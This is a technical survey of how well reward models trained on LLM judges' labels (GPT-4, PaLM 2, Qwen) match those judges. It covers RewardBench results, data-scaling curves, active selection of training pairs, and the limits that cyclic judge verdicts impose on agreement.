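| Judge and student | Labelled examples | Test resembles training data | Judge's score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Vicuna 7B (output layer) | 100,000 | Yes | 84.2% (later version) | 82.2% |
| GPT-5 and Qwen 3 8B | 73,000 | Yes | 83.0% | 80.5% |
| PaLM 2 L and PaLM 2 XS, summaries | Up to 92,000 | Yes | 78.0% | 74.2% |
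| o3 and an 8B model, people search | 312,000 | Yes | κ = 0.77 | κ = 0.73 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 3B, RewardBench | 10,000 | No | 82.4% | 70.3% |

The last row has the widest gap, but it also has the smallest training set, one of the smaller students and the only unfamiliar test. The table alone can't separate these causes, but some of the studies changed one at a time, which gives a rough idea of how much each matters.

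Unfamiliar material seems to widen the gap most. Huang's group ran the released JudgeLM student on several test sets, so its size and training data were the same throughout. It was 1.9 points behind the later GPT-4 on its own test set, 7.6 points behind on the human-labelled pairs from another project, PandaLM, and 18.2 points behind on MT-Bench, which contains multi-turn conversations.

The number of labelled pairs has a smaller but clear effect. When Zhu's group increased the training data for a 7-billion-parameter student from 10,000 pairs to 100,000, the student's agreement with the test labels rose from 78.9% to 83.7%. A similar gain on RewardBench would close less than half of the 12-point gap, though the effect may not be the same there. With far more data, the gap can disappear. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter reward model, trained on 40 million pairs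 with human guidance, averaged 88.6 across several benchmarks, compared with 86.0 for the combined judges that helped label its data.

The evidence on whether larger students do better is mixed. With 100,000 training pairs, Zhu's students matched 83.7% of the labels at 7 billion parameters, 85.9% at 13 billion and 90.1% at 33 billion. But DeBERTa, a twentieth the size of Vicuna 7B, came within about a point of it. Huang's group suggests that DeBERTa's architecture may be better suited to classification. If so, parameter count is a fair guide to performance only within one family of models.

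The students also received different inputs. The student in *How2Everything* receives the same reference procedure as GPT-5, LinkedIn's student receives the same form of prompt as its judge, and Huang's classifiers on the JudgeLM test read both answers together. A standard reward model scores a single answer without any of these aids. Only Lee's and Zhou's students, of the five in the table, work this way, and they have the two largest gaps in percentage points. The gaps of two or three points for the other students may therefore understate how much accuracy a standard reward model loses, even on familiar material.

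## What did open reward models trained on GPT-4 labels achieve?

In late 2023, two public datasets labelled by GPT-4, UltraFeedback and Nectar, let researchers without a large labelling budget train reward models to reproduce GPT-4's judgments. The best reward model trained on either dataset roughly equalled GPT-4 on three of RewardBench's four main sections. On the fourth, which consists of deliberately tricky chat pairs, it scored 17 points lower.

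### How GPT-4 labelled the data

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) took 63,967 prompts from six existing datasets. For each prompt, they collected answers from four models chosen at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca to GPT-4. The pool included several sizes of the same model family, so answers in a similar style would vary in quality, which makes it harder for a reward model to rely on style alone.

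GPT-4 received all four answers together and rated each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Its instructions defined each score and required a reason for every rating. An answer's score is the average of its four ratings, and the higher-scoring answer in a pair is the preferred one. Four answers make six pairs, so the prompts could have yielded 383,802 pairs. The dataset has 340,025, presumably because it leaves out pairs with equal scores.

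The way the researchers had GPT-4 rate answers affected the reward model's accuracy on one of four sets of human preferences. They also had GPT-4 give each answer a single overall score without seeing the other three. A reward model trained with these scores reached 62.0% accuracy on WebGPT, compared with 65.2% for the original, and did about as well on the other three sets. Neither version had trained on WebGPT. Cui and colleagues suggest that rating different qualities separately is more precise, and that seeing the answers side by side keeps GPT-4's standard consistent.

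UltraRM is a reward model built on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Its main version was trained on three datasets of human preferences as well as GPT-4's labels. Adding the human data raised its average accuracy on the four human-labelled tests from 66.8% to 71.0%. The gains were 4.3, 7.2 and 5.3 points on the three tests that came from the same sources as the added data, but only 0.1 points on the fourth, WebGPT. UltraRM therefore seems to have learned little from the human labels beyond the preferences specific to those sources.

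For Nectar, GPT-4 ranked seven models' answers to each prompt. Finxter's *Starling-7B*, a blog article, puts the dataset at 183,000 prompts and 3.8 million comparisons, which fits the 21 pairs that seven answers make. Zhu, Frick and colleagues, in *Starling-RM-34B*, (a different Zhu from the one behind *JudgeLM*) trained on whole rankings. If r₁ to r₇ are the reward model's scores for the answers from best to worst, the usual loss for a ranking is

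−Σ log( e^(r_k) / (e^(r_k) + … + e^(r₇)) ), summed over k = 1 to 6

This loss treats the ranking as a series of choices, first the best of seven answers, then the best of the remaining six, and so on. With two answers, it is the Bradley–Terry loss. The larger of the two Starling reward models started from Yi-34B-Chat, and the smaller, *Starling-RM-7B-alpha*, from Llama2-7B-Chat. According to its documentation, the larger model is probably biased toward GPT-4's preferences, including longer answers and certain formats.

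Both teams used their reward models to improve a chatbot's results in tests judged by GPT-4. Cui's group had a 13-billion-parameter chatbot write 16 answers to each prompt and kept the one UltraRM scored highest. This raised the chatbot's win rate against an older OpenAI model from 76.5% to 91.5%. The chatbot in Zhu, Frick and colleagues' *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*, trained with the smaller Starling reward model, scored 8.09 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.81 for the model it started from. Because GPT-4 was the judge, these results are better evidence that the reward models had learned GPT-4's preferences than that those preferences were right.

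### Scores beside GPT-4's

RewardBench's reference labels don't depend on GPT-4's judgments in this way. Lambert and colleagues tested the three reward models and prompted GPT-4 to judge the same pairs. The last column is an average over older sets of human preferences.

| Model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Older sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted (January 2024 version) | 95.3 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 86.9 | 70.9 |
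| Starling-RM-34B | 96.9 | 57.2 | 88.2 | 88.5 | 71.4 |
| Starling-RM-7B | 98.0 | 45.6 | 85.8 | 58.0 | 67.9 |
| UltraRM-13B | 96.4 | 55.5 | 56.0 | 62.4 | 72.9 |

The GPT-4 in the top row is a later version than the one that labelled the data, so small differences between its scores and the reward models' scores mean little. The April 2024 version scored 82.7 on reasoning, 4.2 points below the version in the top row. UltraRM's lead on the older sets is unsurprising, since it was trained on data from the same sources.

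With that allowance, Starling-RM-34B matched GPT-4 in every category except hard chat. All three reward models scored above 96% on ordinary chat, where one answer usually comes from a much stronger model than the other.

UltraRM's 31-point deficit on safety has more to do with what the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate than with how well UltraRM learned GPT-4's ratings. Harmlessness was not one of the four aspects rated, and Cui's group didn't deliberately include conversations about safety. UltraRM behaved as a reward model trained to value helpfulness would be expected to. It scored the refusal higher in only 18% of pairs where the prompt asked for something dangerous, but correctly favoured the helpful answer in 94.8% of pairs where a harmless prompt contained an alarming word.

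The choice of pairs also matters. Lambert and colleagues compared two versions of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot trained on UltraFeedback, that differed only in how its developers had filtered the dataset. One scored 74.3 on safety and the other 61.0. The researchers link the difference to the removal of refusals, presumably from the lower-scoring version's data.

UltraRM's weakness in reasoning has a similar explanation. UltraFeedback has little material on mathematics and code, and Cui and colleagues suggest this may be why the chatbot they trained with UltraRM lagged behind GPT-3.5 on those subjects. They also found that GPT-4's verdicts on reasoning questions differed from people's, and that the verdicts of an expert who worked out the correct answers were closer to people's.

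### Why hard chat stayed near chance

Hard chat is a weak point for UltraFeedback models generally. Tülu 2, a family of Llama 2 chatbots, learned from the dataset through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained model can still rank answers, by how much more probable training has made each one:

β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

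Here π is the trained model, π_ref is the model before DPO, and β is a constant. Used this way, the 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2 scored 56.1% on hard chat, only 6.1 points above the 50% expected from guessing.

Errors in GPT-4's labels are one possible explanation, although GPT-4 was about as reliable as a person on ordinary chat. Cui's group had three annotators compare 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with a single annotator 59.7% of the time on average, while pairs of annotators agreed with each other 54.7% to 58.1% of the time.

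Random noise in GPT-4's labels also wouldn't explain why some of these models reliably choose the worse answer. If GPT-4 flipped 30% of its labels at random, 70% would still favor the better answer. A reward model with enough data would then learn the right order, though with less confidence, and one with too little data would be closer to guessing.

Hard chat has two kinds of pairs. In 137 of them, both answers respond to the prompt and are fairly close in quality or differ in how well they follow it. Researchers built the other 319 to fool judges, often by making the worse answer a polished response to a slightly different question. Weighting Lambert's scores for each subset by its size gives:

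| Model | Ordinary close pairs | Adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-34B | 91.2% | 42.6% |
| UltraRM-13B | 85.4% | 47.0% |
| Starling-RM-7B | 79.6% | 31.3% |
| Tülu 2 13B | 73.7% | 51.7% |

(The subset scores put UltraRM at 58.6% on hard chat as a whole, slightly above its figure in the main table.)

Most of the models that scored near 50% were good at the ordinary pairs and worse than chance at the adversarial ones, so they weren't just guessing. Starling-RM-7B got about 100 of the 319 adversarial pairs right, when guessing would give about 160. Even Tülu 2's 51.7% combines 71.6% on one subset with 25.0% on another. These models had apparently learned to reward something that usually accompanies a better answer, such as polish, but that accompanies the worse answer in the adversarial pairs.

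GPT-4 had less of this problem. It got about 339 of the 456 hard chat pairs right. Even if it made no mistakes on the 137 ordinary pairs, it must have been right on at least 202 of the adversarial ones, or 63%. The reward models' failure therefore didn't come only from the judge. A likelier cause is that the answers in UltraFeedback and Nectar were all written for the prompt they appear with, so the reward models seldom had to check during training whether an answer addressed the right question.

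ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model built on the newer Llama 3, scored 76.8% on hard chat in the same 2024 tests, slightly above GPT-4, so the failure isn't inherent in small reward models either.

### How much was the base model?

The 34-billion-parameter Starling reward model scored 81.4 overall on RewardBench, up from 71.4 for the 7-billion-parameter version, which was trained on the same dataset with the same method. Most of the improvement was in reasoning, where the score rose by 30.5 points. On the Starling team's own tests of human preference, truthfulness and safety, the average rose much less, from 73.8% to 76.7%.

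This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the smaller model is a Llama and the larger is a Yi. Tülu 2 is a better test, since its three sizes are all Llama 2 models trained on the same data.

| Tülu 2 | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 71.7 | 97.5 | 56.1 | 73.3 | 71.8 |
| 13B | 73.4 | 95.8 | 58.3 | 78.2 | 73.2 |
| 70B | 76.1 | 97.5 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 74.1 |

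A tenfold increase in the size of the DPO models added 4.4 points overall and only 2.3 in reasoning. DPO models may scale differently from ordinary reward models, but this small gain suggests that much of Starling's 30-point gain in reasoning came from Yi's abilities rather than its size.

The starting point and training method can also matter more than size. Tülu 2 13B and UltraRM-13B are both based on Llama 2 13B and were both trained on UltraFeedback, but Tülu 2 scored 10.8 points higher on reasoning and 22.2 points higher on safety. Tülu 2 was trained to follow instructions before it was trained on the preference pairs with DPO. UltraRM was also trained on human preferences. The comparison doesn't show which of these differences was decisive.

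Base models have improved a good deal since UltraRM and Starling-RM-7B were trained. Zhou's 3-billion-parameter student model from 2026 scored 70.3 on RewardBench after training on 10,000 pairs. UltraRM averaged 67.6 over the benchmark's four main sections and Starling-RM-7B averaged 71.9, but both were trained on many times more labels and have at least twice as many parameters.

### GPT-4's labels against cheap programs

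Unlike these comparisons, *Codifying the Judge* holds the answer pairs fixed and changes only the labels, replacing GPT-4 with a set of short Python programs. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 programs for each dataset. Each program scores an answer on one of ten criteria, such as relevance, readability or logical coherence, using simple text operations and no language model. The researchers kept the programs that agreed best with the reference labels on a small validation set and combined their votes, giving more reliable programs more weight.

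They took 20,000 pairs each from Prometheus and JudgeLM, which come with GPT-4's labels. For each dataset, they trained one copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GPT-4's labels and another on the programs' labels, both with the Bradley–Terry loss.

| Pairs and labels | Labelling cost | Held-out pairs | RewardBench average | Chat | Hard chat | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, GPT-4 | $363.97 | 97.2% | 52.2 | 68.4 | 38.8 | 55.7 | 46.0 |
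| Prometheus, programs | $7.21 | 92.2% | 55.8 | 79.3 | 30.0 | 60.6 | 53.4 |
| JudgeLM, GPT-4 | $296.37 | 90.2% | 57.5 | 67.9 | 38.8 | 65.1 | 58.2 |
| JudgeLM, programs | $6.49 | 82.8% | 61.6 | 67.9 | 44.5 | 72.9 | 61.0 |

GPT-4 also labelled the held-out pairs, so the third column measures agreement with GPT-4, and the students trained on its labels naturally did better there, by 5.0 and 7.5 points. On Prometheus, the student matched GPT-4's labels almost as often as GPT-4.1 did when prompted to judge the same kind of pairs (97.5%). The researchers had removed ties, which partly explains why these figures are higher than those in Huang's test.

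On RewardBench, by contrast, the students trained on program labels outscored those trained on GPT-4 labels, by 3.60 points with the Prometheus pairs and 4.05 points with the JudgeLM pairs. The programs matched GPT-4's labels on 88.8% of Prometheus pairs and 81.1% of JudgeLM pairs, and the students trained on program labels agreed with GPT-4 somewhat more often than the programs did.

The advantage is real but narrow. With test sections of this size, the standard error of a difference between two averages is about 1.4 points, so a lucky choice of test pairs is unlikely to explain it. Variation between training runs could still account for part of it, because each combination of pairs and labels has only one score.

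All four students also performed poorly. The one that agreed with GPT-4 on 97.2% of Prometheus pairs scored 52.2 on RewardBench, barely above guessing and below the 57.3 that Zhou's group measured for the same model before any training. The two projects used different training settings and different answers, but Zhou's much better result with half as many pairs suggests that Prometheus and JudgeLM are poor training data for a general reward model, regardless of who labels them.

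The program labels also didn't do better in every category. On hard chat, they helped with one dataset and hurt with the other, and all four students scored below chance. With the JudgeLM pairs, nearly half of the program labels' 4.05-point advantage came from a single group of mathematics questions, on which the student trained on them scored 97.5% and the other student 83.0%. Both scored slightly below 50% at telling working code from buggy code, so they probably weren't checking the mathematics either. In the mathematics questions, the correct solution is a reference answer and the wrong one is a language model's attempt, and Lambert and colleagues caution that formatting in the reasoning section might give answers away.

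The experiment shows that a reward model that agrees more closely with GPT-4 on the training distribution is not necessarily better on other data. One possible reason is that the programs apply the same few general criteria to every pair, while GPT-4's labels let the reward model learn patterns that hold only in that dataset. Another is that the programs' disagreements with GPT-4 acted as noise and kept the reward model from overfitting. Training on GPT-4's labels, with as many flipped at random as the programs disagreed on, would help distinguish these explanations.

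The programs also depended on GPT-4, which produced the validation labels used to choose and tune them. The quoted costs cover only writing the programs, not these labels. At the same price per pair, 500 validation labels would add about $9 for Prometheus and $7 for JudgeLM, reducing the saving from about 50-fold to a little over 20-fold.

### From GPT-4 labels to mixtures

Developers had reasons to look beyond GPT-4 labels. The licence for Starling-RM-34B, for example, forbids using its dataset to compete with OpenAI. There was also evidence that far fewer human labels could work well. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a reward model trained on 10,000 human-labelled examples that took first place on RewardBench and did particularly well on hard chat. It predicts separate ratings for several qualities rather than which answer wins, and its developers found that this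 better distinguished helpfulness from mere length. But the model has 340 billion parameters, ten times as many as the larger Starling model, so its lead can't be credited to the human labels alone.

Eurus-RM-7B, a 2024 successor to UltraRM, was trained on UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels plus safety comparisons and right and wrong solutions to reasoning problems with checkable answers. With about half as many parameters as UltraRM, it scored 86.3 on reasoning, compared with UltraRM's 62.4, and 81.2 on safety, compared with 56.0. Its hard chat score was 65.6, ten points higher than UltraRM's but still well below GPT-4's. The added data targeted UltraFeedback's gaps, but Eurus-RM-7B also started from a newer base model, Mistral 7B, which may explain some of the improvement.

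By then, many public training sets no longer had a single judge. Preference-700K merges roughly 700,000 pairs from several sources, some labelled by people and some by language models. Skywork-Reward-V2 also combines human guidance with language-model judges. A reward model trained on such a mixture cannot be compared with a single judge, and a high score could come from the human labels, any of the judges or the checkable answers. The clearest measurements of distillation loss therefore still come from smaller experiments in which a known judge labels every pair.

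## How many judge-labelled pairs are needed?

On a single familiar task, about 5,000 pairs can give a reward model nearly all the accuracy it will get from a judge's labels. A general-purpose reward model needs at least tens of thousands, and with fewer than about 2,000 pairs on varied prompts it may do no better than guessing. However, the number of pairs alone is a poor predictor of accuracy. When the same model was trained on each of three datasets of 800,000 pairs, its RewardBench scores differed by as much as 15 points.

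### Learning curves with a prompted judge

In the first version of their paper, from September 2023, Lee and colleagues trained reward models on random subsets of their summarisation pairs, labelled by PaLM 2 L, and measured their accuracy against held-out human preferences. Accuracy was about 60% with 128 pairs, and with 5,000 it was close to the accuracy from the full set of 92,000. At $0.06 per pair, 5,000 labels cost $300, compared with about $5,500 for the full set.

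When the researchers repeated the experiment with human labels, the curve was similar, except that accuracy kept improving slightly as the dataset grew. This is probably because people also labelled the test set, whereas more judge labels only bring the reward model closer to the judge. The judge-trained model's agreement with PaLM 2 L may therefore have kept rising after 5,000 pairs even though its accuracy had levelled off.

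The task was also easy to learn from few examples, because every pair was two summaries of a Reddit post and the reward model started from a model already trained to write such summaries.

Zhou and colleagues used more varied prompts, and their ordinary student needed far more data. They trained it with one pair per instruction, first on 1,000 instructions and then on 10,000.

| Test and judge | 1,000 instructions | 10,000 instructions | Judge |
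|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, GPT-4o | 50.3 | 70.3 | 82.4 |
| RewardBench, Qwen3-14B | 64.6 | 71.8 | 83.9 |
| RM-Bench, GPT-4o | 48.1 | 55.9 | 67.6 |
| RM-Bench, Qwen3-14B | 51.9 | 56.7 | 69.1 |

A reward model trained on 1,000 of GPT-4o's labels scored at about chance level on RewardBench. One trained on 1,000 of Qwen3-14B's labels scored 14 points higher, although the two judges are about equally accurate. With so little data, the difference may come mostly from random variation in training, and there is only one score for each judge at this number of labels.

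These results can't show how many pairs would close the gap. If each further tenfold increase raised RewardBench accuracy as much as the last one did, the student would match GPT-4o at about 40,000 pairs and Qwen3-14B at about 480,000. Both figures are probably too low, since learning curves usually flatten.

A fuller curve exists for human labels. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives a formula for reward models trained on human comparisons of helpfulness:

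accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of pairs. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the data adds about one percentage point, increasing it tenfold adds 3.5 points, and making the model ten times as large adds 1.6. The JudgeLM students, trained on GPT-4's labels, improved at a broadly similar rate. Their agreement with the test labels rose by 4.8 points as the number of training pairs grew from 10,000 to 100,000.

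By this formula, going from 5,000 to 92,000 pairs should add more than four points, but Lee's reward models gained little over that range with AI labels. The formula doesn't carry over well to other data, though. On a summarisation dataset, the paper that gives the formula reports a sharp change in behaviour between models with a few hundred million parameters and a few billion, which made simple predictions difficult.

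### Learning curves with a reward model as the judge

Some researchers label the pairs with a large reward model instead of a prompted judge, which lets them label hundreds of thousands of pairs cheaply. A large reward model is also easier to copy than a prompted judge, because the reward model trained on its labels only has to reproduce another scoring function.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had a 6-billion-parameter reward model label 100,000 pairs in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They set aside a tenth for testing and trained student reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, students of every size were barely better than chance. Beyond that, they all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The larger students didn't start improving with much less data, although the researchers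 mention that some of their other internal results contradict this.

Small datasets also mean fewer training steps, which could have explained the poor results. To check, Gao and colleagues trained the students for four passes over the same pairs instead of one, but the students did not select better answers. One pass over four times as many pairs did substantially better, so the students needed new comparisons rather than more training on the old ones.

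Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, extended this kind of experiment to larger models and proposed a formula for the effect of data. Their labels came from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and their students had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then had each student choose the best of up to 8,192 answers to a new prompt. The 70-billion-parameter model scored the chosen answers, and the researchers measured how far these scores exceeded the average. They call this the reward gain, and predict that

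reward gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K limits how far the policy can move from its starting point, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Picking the best of N answers gives K = log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 8.0 for 8,192 answers.

The square root of the logarithm comes from a simplified model in which the rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. Ranking 100 answers by comparing every pair takes 4,950 comparisons, and the best answer will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Ranking 775 answers this way takes about 300,000 comparisons, and the best will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. Sixty times as many comparisons therefore raise the gain by only about a quarter. A more efficient method than comparing every pair could not make the gain grow faster than √log M, because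 M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the expected best of 2M draws grows no faster than that.

The formula gives nearly the same increase, 22%, because the square root of log M rises from 2.92 at M = 5,000 to 3.55 at M = 300,000. This assumes that K is not the smaller term. If it is, more comparisons don't help, so Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in proportion to log M.

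The formula fitted the measured gains well. For the smallest student, it explained 99.2% of the variation across ten dataset sizes, compared with 80.3% for a curve proportional to √M and 57.1% for a straight line. A curve in log M, without the square root, did almost as well at 99.0%. Each fit included a free constant, so a 22% rise in √log M need not produce a 22% rise in reward.

The formula describes the reward gained by selecting answers, not pairwise accuracy, so it doesn't imply that accuracy rises by 22%. Accuracy counts every test pair equally, whereas choosing one answer from thousands depends on how well the student ranks the top few. A student could become more accurate on ordinary pairs without choosing better answers.

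The comparison counts also can't be equated with those in most preference datasets, because Aouad's group used 300 pairs for every prompt and enlarged the dataset by adding prompts. Their 5,000 comparisons cover only about 17 prompts, while a typical dataset of that size would cover thousands. The smallest run, with 600 comparisons, used two prompts and made a single update to the student's weights. The experiment is therefore evidence of steeply diminishing returns, but it doesn't show how many pairs an ordinary dataset needs.

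### When more pairs add nothing

*Skywork-Reward-V2* tested the effect of quantity using an early collection of 16 million pairs from public datasets. Adding 12 million pairs with their original labels didn't improve a reward model that had been trained on a small, carefully checked set. When the pairs were filtered and labels corrected first, performance rose steadily as more pairs were added.

After training on about 290,000 of the curated pairs, or 1.8% of the collection, an 8-billion-parameter reward model overtook the previous best open one, which had 70 billion parameters. But producing those pairs took much more work than labelling them once, because the filtering relied on human-verified labels, several language models and repeated rounds of training.

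In a test of one round of curation, filtering with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. In a separate comparison, annotators improved the reward model by 0.4 points when they were given only the conversation and the two answers, and by 3.2 when they also had written guidelines, search engines and AI assistants.

Many of the discarded pairs were useful once their preferred and rejected answers were swapped. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks after training on 26 million curated pairs. A version also trained on these swapped pairs averaged 88.6.

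Twelve million labels from one good judge might still be useful. The uncurated pairs came from more than 40 sources with different labelling methods, so some of the labels probably contradicted one another. A single judge applies roughly the same standard throughout, although labelling more pairs doesn't remove its consistent mistakes.

The source of the answers can matter as much as the labels. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three websites, using readers' votes as labels. The model scored 84.4 on RewardBench when trained on pairs from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, 77.0 with Reddit and 69.0 with Quora.

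### Choosing which pairs to label

A developer with a limited labelling budget can try to choose the most informative pairs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of choosing pairs on about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote answers. A reward model estimated each answer's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate, and a selection rule used the estimates to pick two answers for the judge, Qwen3-235B, to label. The reward model then learned from the judge's labels before the next batch.

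The researchers trained a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model on each finished dataset and tested each model on RewardBench 2. The judge rated answers from 1 to 5, and the quality gap in the table is the average difference between its ratings of the two answers in a pair.

| How the two answers were chosen | Quality gap | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.96 | 56.8 |
| Both likely to be among the best (DTS) | 0.27 | 51.4 |
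| One likely to be good, one likely to be bad (DRTS) | 2.78 | 60.2 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality (DeltaUCB) | 2.59 | 62.9 |
| Always the same large and small Qwen models, no judge (DeltaQwen) | 1.63 | 39.0 |
| The judge itself | | 74.4 |

Pairs of two strong answers produced a worse reward model than random pairs did. Such pairs are harder to label reliably and give the reward model few examples of bad answers. DeltaQwen's pairs differed more in quality than random pairs, but the resulting reward model still scored 17.8 points lower. DeltaQwen's answers always came from the same two models, and Melikidze and colleagues attribute the lower score to this lack of diversity.

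Active selection reduced the number of pairs needed by less for reward models than for chatbots. When the researchers trained chatbots directly on the preferences with DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB worked better than 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match the full dataset without active selection, a reduction of about a third.

Even that saving is uncertain. In the table's single runs, random selection gained 27.8 points over the untrained model, and DeltaUCB gained 6.1 points more. In a separate check with five random seeds, the average gain was 28.2 points for the DeltaUCB reward models and 27.7 for the DRTS ones. The researchers tuned some settings separately for reward models and for DPO, which may explain why the check gave lower scores than the table.

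The saving also covers only the judge's labels. Random selection needs two answers per prompt, while the other rules choose from 30. In this project, generating all 30 answers took about as much computing power as having the judge rate them all. At that ratio, labelling 60,000 random pairs would take less computing power than selecting and labelling 40,000. Selection makes more sense when labels cost much more than answers, as they do with human experts or an expensive judge.

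After training on 60,000 labels, the student was still less accurate than the judge, Qwen3-235B. With random pairs, it was 17.6 points less accurate and had closed 61% of the gap between the untrained model and the judge. With DeltaUCB, it was 11.5 points less accurate and had closed 75% of the gap.

### What sets the number

The range of tasks matters most, and the data has to suit those tasks. Zhou and colleagues found that the Skywork model trained on 40 million pairs scored 81.3% on a test of Arabic preferences, while a model of the same size trained on 70,000 pairs scored 83.2%. But data from a narrow subject can still teach general preferences. In *WorldPM*, a model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board scored 83.3 on RewardBench, nearly as high as the model trained on the whole site.

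A small student may stop benefiting from more pairs sooner than a large one. Wang and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million StackExchange pairs. All of them kept improving on tests with deliberately flawed answers. On questions with objectively correct answers, the larger models improved on more of the tests, while the smaller ones improved little or not at all. The Skywork results show a similar limit. After training on the same 26 million pairs, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 student averaged 70.9 across the seven benchmarks, and the 8-billion-parameter one averaged 79.3.

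More data can compensate for random errors in the labels. If a judge flips a fraction e of its labels at random, the student needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs to learn the same preference equally well. That is 1.6 times as many for 10% errors, 2.8 times for 20%, and about nine times when a third of the labels are flipped. In practice the increase is probably smaller, because judges make more mistakes on close pairs, where a mistake matters less. Aouad and colleagues tested noise of this kind, which changed 33.6% of the labels, and reward still rose with the number of comparisons along a curve of the same shape.

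The number of pairs needed also depends on what the student must match. *WorldPM* found no clear improvement with more data on tests of subjective preference, some of which used an AI's verdicts as the reference. Wang's group suggests that training made the models less sensitive to style, while some of these tests reward a particular style, such as longer answers. More general preference data may therefore do little to bring a student closer to a judge that strongly favours certain styles, and labels from that judge would be needed instead.

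The student can also learn more from each pair if the judge provides more than a verdict. In Zhou's full method, the judge rewrites the weaker answer and scores both versions. With GPT-4o as the judge, the student trained this way on 1,000 instructions scored 76.1 on RewardBench, while the ordinary student scored 70.3 with 10,000. The judge does more work per instruction, so judge costs fall by less than a factor of ten.

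Once extra pairs stop helping, money may be better spent on a more accurate judge. Lee and colleagues recommend this for summarisation, where labels from PaLM 2 L matched human preferences 78.0% of the time, compared with 73.8% for the smaller PaLM 2 S. If 5,000 pairs are enough, labelling them with a judge that costs 18 times as much per label costs about the same as labelling all 92,000 pairs with the cheaper judge.

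## What can a single score not carry over from a judge?

Some of the gap between a judge and a reward model trained on its labels would remain even with unlimited training data, because the reward model reads one answer at a time and returns one number. It can't reproduce verdicts that contradict one another, or verdicts that change with the order of the answers or the judge's instructions. At the rates researchers have measured, contradictory verdicts lower the highest possible agreement between the two by a few percentage points. Sensitivity to order can lower it far more, but developers can remove that problem before training.

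### Cycles

If a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a reward model that gives each answer a single score can match at most two of these verdicts. Ranking A first, B second and C third, for example, misses the preference for C over A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can reproduce a set of preferences if and only if they are transitive, meaning that whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. The proof doesn't depend on a particular formula linking scores to preferences, so replacing the Bradley–Terry loss wouldn't help.

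Now suppose the judge compares every pair among several answers to a prompt, and a share c of all triples (sets of three answers) form a cycle. Any scoring misses at least one of the three pairs in each cyclic triple. Every pair belongs to the same number of triples, so the average agreement over all pairs is at most

(1 − c) × 1 + c × 2/3 = 1 − c/3

The true ceiling can be lower than the formula gives. If one answer beats three others that form a cycle, one of the four triples is cyclic, so the formula gives a ceiling of 91.7%. But the best possible scores match only five of the six pairs, or 83.3%.

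Soft labels can conflict even without a cycle. If the judge gives A a 0.7 probability of beating B, and B a 0.7 probability of beating C, Bradley–Terry scores that fit both labels imply 0.84 for A against C. If the judge's label for that pair is only 0.6, no scores fit all three labels. The scores with the lowest loss give 0.60 for each of the first two pairs and 0.70 for A against C, so the student is most confident about the pair the judge was least sure of. Agreement is still 100%, because the student and the judge pick the same winner in every pair.

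### How often judges' verdicts form cycles

A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would produce cycles in 25% of triples, since two of the eight combinations of verdicts are cyclic. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured the rate of cycles for two OpenAI models, which compared answers from sets of three chatbots, with each pair shown in both orders. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates for long answers to questions.

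| Judge | Material | Non-transitive triples | Ceiling from 1 − c/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Chatbot answers | 4.0–8.5% | 97.2–98.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Chatbot answers | 20.9–22.9% | 92.4–93.0% |
| Four models, including GPT-4o-mini | Summaries, judged on coherence | 0.8–4.1% | 98.6–99.7% |
| GPT-4o | Long answers | 4.7% | 98.4% |
| Llama-4 | Long answers | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| Gemini-2.5 | Long answers | 15.3% | 94.9% |

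The last column treats every non-transitive triple as a full cycle. The rates for long answers exclude some triples in which one answer beat both others. Those triples can't be cyclic, so including them would lower the rates and raise the ceilings.

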